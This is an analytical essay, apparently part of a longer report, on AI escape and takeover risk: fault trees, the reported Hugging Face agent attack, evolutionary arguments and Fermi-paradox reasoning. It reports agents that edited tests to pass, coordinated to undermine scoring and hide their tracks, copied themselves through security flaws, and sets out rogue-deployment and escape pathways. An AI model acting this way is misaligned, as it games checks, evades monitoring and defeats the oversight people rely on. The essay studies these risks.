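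The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport observes in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that the vast majority of AI systems that perform at or above human level are predictable and controllable. This is good evidence that superhuman skill alone does not make a system break free. It is less reassuring about general-purpose agents, because they may be able to run commands on other people's computers, while a program that only plays chess cannot.

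### What an escaped AI still needs

An AI that leaves its developer's computers still needs others powerful enough to run it before it can achieve its goals. Kraus gives 500 billion parameters as an illustrative size for a large model. At two bytes each, they would fill a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Just holding them in memory would require 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many companies rent out such machines, but the AI would have to pay for them or steal the computing time, and either could lead to its detection.

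Repeated chances of detection now work against the AI. If somebody has a 1 per cent chance of noticing it each day, it has only a 16 per cent chance of staying hidden for 180 days (0.99¹⁸⁰). Here too the chances may be linked, because an AI that has found a blind spot in the monitoring could stay in it for months.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped but achieved none of their goals. Most of them, including the coordinators, stopped all at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, according to 80,000 Hours, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The company needed an emergency response but suffered no major damage. A target with weaker security might have fared worse.

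Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. To take over the world, Sable has to get past its safeguards, steal a copy of itself, run the copy in secret, gain access to biology laboratories and start a pandemic, among other things. Each step is an opportunity to stop it. Developers could use cheap, fast models to read everything a more powerful AI writes, and laboratories could improve their security. By then there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop a rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to side with each other, because nobody would know how to make any of them loyal to people.

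Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would get past the obstacles quickly. In *AGI Ruin*, he gives the example of an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture would build tiny machines, after which the AI would no longer need human industry. Kraus doubts it would be so easy, particularly for an only moderately superhuman AI, which might design such machines well and still need many slow experiments to make them work.

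Nobody can rule out Yudkowsky's scenario for an AI as far above us as we are above mice. The obstacles outside the box probably matter a great deal for the first AIs that exceed the best humans in most fields, because people would still own the factories and run the power stations. An AI could avoid some of these obstacles by hiding inside its developer's systems, where it would already have chips and electricity.

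### How the steps combine

The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum set out these dependencies in a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, six conditions must all hold:

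1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly than most writers, to include anything that keeps an AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage". This is Bostrom's term for enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. By this definition, an AI that left its sandbox but was then kept from gaining that advantage would still be contained.

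The third condition holds only if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail and containment of the resulting superintelligence fails too. (The paper switches between "or" and "and" here, but its explanation requires both.) The limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft one, which gives them time. Containment can fail because the AI escapes or because its makers never contained it.

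Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain, but some invented figures can illustrate how much difference escape makes. Suppose the limits on self-improvement fail 80 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of developers use no containment for a superintelligence, and people fail to make the AI's goals safe half the time. The other four conditions each have a 90 per cent chance. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

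| Chance that a contained superintelligence escapes | Chance that containment fails, as Barrett and Baum define it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 52% | 17% |
| 100% | 80% | 26% |

With these figures, the chance of catastrophe is about one in four if escape is certain. It is still 8 per cent with a perfect box, because some developers don't use one. Halving the chance that people fail to make the AI's goals safe would halve the final figure in every row, so in this example safe goals are at least as valuable as a better box.

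Barrett and Baum also assume, for their analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Many readers would disagree. If losing control does count as a catastrophe, the last three conditions no longer matter, and the chance in the middle row rises from 17 to 42 per cent.

A fault tree is better at showing how separate failures combine than how an organisation lets them happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies another safety engineering method, which analyses people and machines as one control structure to find failures in how it works. This method suits the OpenAI incident because no single broken part explains what went wrong. In June an alert worked and reached the staff, who decided to let the test continue.

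### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, came away much more alarmed than she had expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. A typical case then was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks.

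The 50 per cent measures distance, not probability. Cotra, who stresses that this is her personal view, thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents the motive to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She calls this a rogue deployment, and at the end of August she expected the best agents to be capable of one within six months. The hidden agents might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, they could gain control of it and eventually seize power from governments and armies that depended on its systems. She did not predict that all this would happen within six months.

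In her scenario, the agents would use their developer's computers and money, which answers the objection that an escaped AI would have neither. The July agents' poor concealment does not reassure her, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

Critics dispute how formidable the agents were. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told a programme featured in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Newport objects to reading motives into the agents' written reasoning, which he thinks may only rationalise what they had already done. His objection weakens claims about what the agents wanted, but they still exchanged the messages and broke into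 the servers.

Kapoor and Narayanan have published the most thorough disagreement. They accept that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but unlike Khlaaf they do not think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, arguing that an agent does harm in some specific way, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that people can build defences against each. They would put extra money into controlling agents before trying to perfect the agents' goals, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

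Cotra's "halfway" measures how badly the agents behaved, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right that this is a poor measure of how close the agents came to power. The agents would still have had to stay hidden for months, win over newer models and take control of a company whose staff could switch them off. Each seems much harder than anything they did in July. But Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on companies making the right investments, and they concede they have already overestimated companies once.

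Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while the harm is still small, whereas Cotra fears that the next group of agents will hide better and that July's warning may be the last. Her six months end in late February 2027. If a company discovers a small rogue deployment and shuts it down, both sides will have been partly right. If nobody reports one, the agents may have been unable or unwilling to set one up, or the company may have failed to find it.

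## Do smarter species displace others, and does that carry over to AI?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, fears that AI could put humans in a similar position. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he called this the gorilla problem and asked "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines (quoted in *The Selfish Machine*). His comparison is probably the best-known argument from nature for the claim that AI tends to overtake the species that builds it.

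The human and gorilla lineages split about ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, as Campanella writes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024). Gorillas declined because people cleared forest for farms and hunted for meat, not because people set out to control them. Russell's argument therefore holds even if the AI is not hostile to us.

Spelled out, it is an inference from analogy:

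1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, and humans now control what happens to gorillas.
2. Superhuman AI would be more intelligent than humans.
3. Superhuman AI would therefore probably control what happens to humans.

The comparison with other species applies to AI only if intelligence is what gave humans their advantage, and if humans and AI compete for some of the same things, as humans and gorillas compete for land. AI must also have interests of its own, as a rival species would.

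### Was intelligence the cause?

Intelligence surely contributed a lot to human dominance. *The Selfish Machine* reports that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals, which human strength and speed don't explain. The paper gives particular credit to collective intelligence. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time, people with brains much like ours were fairly rare. They came to dominate after taking up farming, multiplying, and building up knowledge over many generations.

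So intelligence alone was not enough. This is only mildly comforting, because AIs can pool what they learn much faster than people can, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

Humans have displaced a great many species, including several large mammals that they hunted to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Other intelligent animals have not taken over. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent, and they are endangered. Because humans did the displacing in all of these cases, the cases are good evidence about humans but much weaker evidence about intelligence in general.

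Species have also displaced others without being smarter. A fungus has wiped out dozens of frog species. Argentine ants drive out native ants largely by outnumbering them. When Europeans colonised the Americas, smallpox and other diseases killed a large share of the inhabitants, who were no less intelligent than the colonists.

Many animals far less intelligent than humans do well beside them. Rats and pigeons live off cities, though people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But rats survive because they are small, breed quickly and eat almost anything. Humans, like gorillas, are large and breed slowly.

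It is harder to say whether humans and AI would compete for the same things. An AI does not need food, but it runs on electricity, and data centres use land and water. How much it would take depends on its goals, even if more resources would help with many different goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. The outcome also depends on what the stronger party wants. The mountain gorilla population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect it. These gorillas still depend on humans, so they have the gorilla problem as Russell defines it, but they are not dying out.

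The analogy is weakest where it compares AI to a rival species. People choose an AI's training data, decide which behaviour to reward, and can withdraw a model they dislike, whereas no ape chose any human trait. Biology also suggests possibilities other than rivalry. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether humans and AI could merge into a single "evolutionary individual", much as simpler cells once joined to form complex ones.

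### No earlier cases to count

A claim about what *tends* to happen to intelligent species needs examples of species that built something more intelligent than themselves, and there are none on record. People have bred animals for thousands of years without producing one smarter than its breeders.

A standard formula shows how little anyone can read from an empty record. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time, if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials and every possible rate seemed equally likely at the start:

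(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2, which only restates its starting assumption. A single case would move the figure to 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the outcome, and a different starting assumption would change all of these figures. The lack of past disasters isn't reassuring either, because a first case has no precedent whether it ends well or badly.

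If we fill the gap with a broader class of cases, the answer depends on which class we choose. The record is reassuring if AI counts as another human technology, because no earlier technology has taken over from its makers, but it looks grim if AI counts as a more intelligent species arriving in our habitat. AI has something in common with both classes but doesn't fit either one well.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

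A good account of *why* AI would overtake its makers could make up for the missing cases. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety offers one based on evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
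- Some kinds leave more copies than others.

Natural selection does not require DNA. AIs differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones, and customers adopt some models more widely than others. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI and that it usually favours selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it.

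His example is a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the second instruction has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Likewise, a firm can easily drop an AI that is simple to switch off, but will probably keep one that has become entangled in its daily operations.

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect humans. Animals often help those who can return the favour, and humans may soon have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are less closely related to any AI than to cows. AIs might cooperate very well with each other and leave humans out.

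Hendrycks supports his argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, it reduces to

change in the average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an AI has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if AIs with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

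Suppose 1 per cent of AIs have a selfish trait that leads to 10 per cent more copies of them than of the others in every generation. They would be the majority after 49 generations. That would take humans more than a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks that several generations of AI could eventually fit into minutes.

Hendrycks thinks a gradual spread of many AIs is more likely than a single AI escaping from a laboratory and suddenly controlling the world. In the gradual scenario, companies and governments hand AIs one decision after another because their competitors are doing the same, so no AI has to break out.

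### The reply from domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. But dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. An aggressive dog may leave no offspring because its owner has it put down. Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection produces selfish creatures, but that people with foresight do the selecting in AI. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

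In terms of the Price equation, the dispute is about whether the covariance between selfishness and the number of copies an AI leaves is positive. If developers find and discard 20 per cent of the selfish AIs in each generation of the example, selfish AIs leave an average of 0.88 copies for every copy that an ordinary AI leaves (1.1 × 0.8), and the trait dies out. The trait spreads if developers catch fewer than about 9 per cent, which could happen if it also helped an AI to pass its tests.

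Hendrycks anticipated the objection and sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection here, because developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. On his view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it. Poor security before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am.

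They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works. Breeders had the same problem before anyone knew about genes, and they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

A recent experiment shows how selection can damage a trait nobody meant to change. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. The agents did hard arithmetic for 25 rounds and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they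 wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. A third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced agents at random.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens used, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
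| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes under random replacement could be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy in the second market was not. Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming. Selection favoured short answers, and Claude gets arithmetic wrong when it does not write out the steps.

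By Boudry and Friederich's standard, these agents were fully domesticated, since the researchers controlled all the copying. But a market that charged only for length still ended up with agents that were nearly always wrong. This supports Hendrycks's worry that competition can erode qualities people care about. It does not show that competition produces a desire to dominate, because the agents had no chance to dominate in the experiment.

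OpenAI's experience fits the domestication view less well. OpenAI controlled the training, the equivalent of breeding, of the model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face, yet that training reinforced elaborate cheating that OpenAI did not want. Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, misused what they found outside their sandboxes far less often than Mythos 5 had. This looks like successful breeding, although evaluation awareness makes it hard to be sure. Human control over reproduction evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee that people get the traits they want.

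### When would AI go feral?

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and breeds as it likes. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. An AI would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. For blind selection to begin, the copies would also have to vary. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs then competed for computing power and money over many generations, the survivors would probably be selfish and dangerous.

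They doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its development to natural selection, which is clumsy, when it could redesign itself deliberately. That is a fair point about evolution, but whether natural selection was responsible would matter little to people who had lost control of such an AI.

In spring 2026, press reports warned that AI "species" might soon evolve like organisms. The reports were based on *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published on 20 April in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current trends may soon produce systems capable of Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, which is close to the difference between domesticated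 and feral animals.

They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich because they think breeding can weaken the breeder's control. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, which made neither harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence and so, in the paper's words, are "closing the very gap that enables human control".

Evolving AI could be dangerous without being very intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no brain. Humans and AI also share resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later take some that people need. AI could also evolve faster than any organism, because it can pass on what it has learned and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations.

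Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect control selects for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose a clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of a million self-copying programs, except for ten that can evade it. About 1,000 ordinary programs and the ten evasive ones remain, so the evasive share has risen from 0.001 to about 1 per cent. If the population grows back in those proportions, a second clean-up raises the share to about 91 per cent.

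Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, and thinks it will probably appear at some point. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits that early humans wiped out several large animals, but says those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AIs to hunt the feral ones. This defence depends on the domesticated AIs staying loyal and keeping up with the feral ones.

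In their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws in the target machines. They say that this copying did not result from evolution but could make it possible. The experiments are evidence that AI can copy itself, which is one condition for going feral, but not that a population of AIs would vary and compete in the wild over many generations. If the copies were exact, natural selection would have no differences to act on.

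Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that the "goals" of today's systems are narrow targets, with none of the self-interest that evolution gave animals. He added that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. This is true of a model nobody is running, but it poorly describes agents that worked together for days on a project their operators had not given them.

Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Müller and his co-authors want all reproduction of AI to stay under complete, centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until somebody defines it in measurable terms. Open-weight models are already beyond centralised control because anyone can download, alter and copy them. Boudry expects their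 users to take AI in many different directions, like the thousands of medieval farmers who each bred their own crops. But any one of those users could release a self-replicating agent.

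## Does the silent sky show that civilisations are overtaken by their AI?

No species on Earth is known to have been overtaken by AI that it built, so some people look for cases elsewhere in the universe. Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation. If civilisations usually build AI and lose control of it, that might explain why.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?", meaning alien civilisations. The galaxy has so many stars that even if each had only a modest chance of hosting intelligent life, many civilisations should have arisen, and we should see some trace of them. Scientists call the conflict between this expectation and the lack of any visible trace the Fermi paradox.

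Distance is a weak explanation for the silence. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 point that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could spread through the whole galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, and many stars are older. In 1980 Frank Tipler added that probes could copy themselves along the way, and concluded that no other intelligent beings exist.

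*The Great Filter* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, turned the puzzle into an argument about our own future. It listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads visibly across space. They include the first molecules that copy themselves, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals with big brains. Humans are at the eighth step. Nothing we can see has completed the ninth, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Our prospects may be good if that step is behind us, but if it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation that gets as far as we have. Hanson thought that finding alien life would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

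Even a small part of the filter would be a serious obstacle if it were still ahead. None of the more than 10²⁰ stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the chance per star is presumably below about one in 10²⁰. According to *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010), if a tenth of that filter, counted in powers of ten, is still to come, humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of spreading visibly. Failing to spread need not mean extinction, since a civilisation that always stopped its members from leaving would look just as silent.

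### Succeeded by machines, or destroyed by them?

The historian of science Steven Dick has argued that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial. The astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Susan Schneider have defended similar views. A civilisation might need only a few centuries to go from radio to machines smarter than itself, and the machines could then last for billions of years. The argument concerns what aliens would be like and does not explain why we see none. It also does not imply a hostile takeover, because the makers might have merged with their machines or died out for some other reason.

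The idea that AI destroys civilisations is meant to explain the silence. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, reached it largely by elimination. He argued that natural disasters are too rare, that climate change is slow enough for people to respond to, and that humanity survived the nuclear threat of the Cold War, whereas AI is harder to control and less well understood. He also used the second species argument, with Neanderthals in place of gorillas. Bailey admitted that no astrobiological evidence yet shows AI to be the filter. His argument by elimination is also weak, since a few decades without a nuclear war are little evidence of how most civilisations would fare over thousands of years.

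The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI improves much faster than space travel, because software does not have to contend with the energy, materials and harsh conditions of space travel. A civilisation will therefore probably build superhuman AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone. Rival groups might start a nuclear war with AI weapons, or a superhuman AI might release a virus to get rid of makers it considered a nuisance. Garrett estimated that if such disasters strike almost every civilisation before it settles other planets, a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

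He then put this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate the number *N* of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n* × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

The first three factors are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, and the number of habitable planets in each system. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then advanced technology. Garrett used an optimistic 0.1 for their product. That gives *N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*, or one or two civilisations at a time. Current radio searches could easily miss so few.

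The calculation shows that a short lifetime is consistent with the silence, but it is not evidence that lifetimes are short. Garrett derived *L* from the assumption that AI destroys civilisations before they settle other planets. He acknowledged that many biologists would put the three life factors far below 0.1. If the product of those factors were one in a billion, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilisations on average, even if each lasted a billion years.

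### Where are the AIs?

An AI that replaced its makers could itself spread through space, and it should be at least as visible as they would have been. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, made this objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI had ever escaped control and remade the reachable universe to suit its goals, we would see the results in our part of the universe. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Gregory Lewis, 2015) quotes Hanson making the same point: the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

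The filter is supposed to explain why we see no civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales", as Hanson put it in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021). The objection is that AI takeover would not explain this, because a galaxy full of machines would be such a civilisation, whatever had happened to the people who built the first one.

Suppose AI replaced 1,000 civilisations within our view, and each AI independently had a 1 per cent chance of expanding visibly. The chance that we would see none of them is

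0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004 per cent. For silence to be as likely as not, fewer than about one AI in 1,400 could expand visibly. With only ten replaced civilisations, the chance of silence would be about 90 per cent. So the silence is evidence against a crowded universe in which AIs often take over and spread, but it hardly counts against a few takeovers.

Self-replicating probes would make a single exception very noticeable. Centauri Dreams describes how the astronomer David Kipping extended Hart's and Tipler's reasoning to other galaxies. He calculated that if probes travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, those from one galaxy in every 240,000 would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Nobody knows whether such probes can survive the journey and keep copying themselves for that long, but their makers would not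 have to travel with them.

### AIs that die or stay quiet

One reply is that the AIs die along with their makers. Garrett needs something like this, because he grants that a machine civilisation would be well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. In one of his scenarios, a nuclear war would destroy both. But there people use AI as a weapon before it is superhuman, and no AI has to escape or have goals of its own. In his other scenario, a superhuman AI releases a virus, and the AI survives and could expand. It is hard to see why an AI clever enough to defeat a species would then destroy itself nearly every time.

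Bailey suggested that competitive AIs may be moving through space and killing any civilisation that reveals itself. Hanson had considered such hunters in 1998 and doubted that they would stay hidden. If settling a planetary system took few resources, hunters that settled the systems they visited would have more resources for building other hunters, and their competitors would have fewer resources.

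The AIs might also not seek to expand. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio have suggested that machines would not evolve by natural selection and so need not be expansionist. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reviews several similar ideas, including that advanced civilisations may concentrate on dense, efficient computers instead of expanding, or may wait for the universe to cool so that computing takes less energy. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI would make civilisations more rational, and that they would then give up expansion if their main reasons for it were prestige and romance.

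This explanation requires nearly all civilisations to make the same choice. Hanson argued that even a society absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for its computers, and that a few dissenters are enough to start an expansion. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord objected similarly to explanations in which civilisations destroy themselves. A mechanism that stopped 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox.

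But the AIs' choices might be linked. If expansion is physically impractical, or every sufficiently intelligent system finds the same good reason not to expand, then 1,000 AIs are no more likely to break the silence than one. Someone who gives this a 50 per cent chance should put the chance of silence in the earlier example at about 50 per cent, because the 0.004 per cent figure applies only if the choices aren't linked. So the objection doesn't rule out quiet AIs, but it does show that explaining the silence by AI requires a second assumption about what AIs do after they take over, and we have no evidence for that assumption.

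Ivliev himself proposes that AIs would expand quietly. He imagines a civilisation whose machines can mine, build and repair things in space with little help from living beings. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Because a probe needs so little energy, almost any civilisation that cared about its survival would send out backups of its knowledge and its biology. The probes would be small, use little power and rarely send signals. Searches for galaxies that give off huge amounts of waste heat would miss them.

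Ivliev, who proposes a "quiet expansion filter", thinks that if old civilisations of this kind had existed near enough, some of their probes would probably have reached our neighbourhood. He concludes that such civilisations probably never arose within reach of us, so despite the filter's name, he does not explain the silence by hidden probes. He also concludes that the difficult step may be getting safely through AI and into self-sustaining space industry. This is consistent with Garrett's disaster but adds no evidence for it, because Ivliev's argument works equally well if life itself is rare. His idea could be tested by searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive machines.

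### Life may simply be rare

If life or intelligence hardly ever arises, we don't need a future disaster to explain the silent sky. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes largely from treating guesses as known numbers. In their simplest example, the chance of a civilisation around any one star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

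But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few very crowded galaxies offset the many sparse ones. So an empty galaxy is no longer surprising, even with the same ranges.

The real uncertainty is far greater, because nobody knows how often life arises on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues judged that the scientific uncertainty about this rate covers at least 200 powers of ten. They combined it with ranges for the other factors in the Drake equation and worked out how different kinds of silence should change the result.

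| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar civilisation has spread to our location | 99.6% | 85% |

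Sandberg and colleagues also asked which factor the silence should make people revise. Their median estimate for the share of planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while their median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of about two at most. This directly undermines the inference from the silence that civilisations die young. We know so little about the origin of life that nearly all of the revision falls on that factor.

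Their figures depend on their judgement of how wide to make the ranges. They report that the conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven powers of ten, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable were extremely uncertain. Finding life that had arisen independently on Jupiter's moon Europa would probably rule out most of the very low rates and make a filter ahead of us look more likely.

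Life's early appearance on Earth does not show that life starts easily. Hanson explained why using the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails. When he succeeds, though, each of the three hardest locks takes between 0.20 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the hardest is 100 times as hard as the easiest of the three. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every step needed to produce them happened in time, so even an extremely unlikely step can appear to have happened quickly.

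This also undermines part of Bailey's elimination. He dismissed a rare origin of life by arguing that Earth should count as a typical planet, but all observers live on planets where life arose, however few such planets there are.

### The sky that nobody could see

We also could not have evolved in a place that an expanding AI had already taken over, so anyone who can study the sky must live somewhere such an AI has not reached. The calculation with 1,000 civilisations instead assumed that humans would be here to look whatever the AIs did, even if one had turned the Earth into computers a billion years ago.

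Bailey gives a formula for this effect, from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and uses it for disasters such as asteroid impacts. Applied to the sky, let *P* be the chance that an AI took over a region like ours before people could evolve, and *Q* the chance that people would evolve there anyway. The chance that people find their own region taken is then

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 1 per cent, the result is about 1 per cent. People would almost always find their surroundings untouched, even if AIs had taken half of all such regions.

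They might still see a distant expansion before it arrived, but the warning could be short. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us. An AI spreading from there at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 10 million years after the light that first showed it. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive 9 billion years after. Our existence therefore largely explains why we see no very fast expansion, but slow ones should be visible to many observers for a long time.

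Kipping found that luck does not easily explain why we live in an unfilled part of the universe. If expansion fills half the universe, a slightly higher rate of launches would fill nearly all of it. The rate must therefore be either extremely low or within a narrow range for us to live in an unfilled part. He also noted that technological species like us may seldom arise in a universe with very few launches.

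Whether that counts against such a universe depends on a disputed rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers. Suppose a coin toss creates two people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Under SIA, a person who knows only this, and that they exist, should think heads twice as likely as tails.

Grace applied the rule to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*. She imagined three planets and three equally likely places for the filter, two before our stage and one after it. If the filter is in either of the earlier places, one planet reaches our stage. If it is in the later place, all three do. SIA therefore weights the three cases 1 : 1 : 3, which raises the chance that the filter is ahead from 33 to 60 per cent. With a realistic number of planets, a filter ahead would be close to certain. This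 is nearly the opposite of what Sandberg and colleagues concluded.

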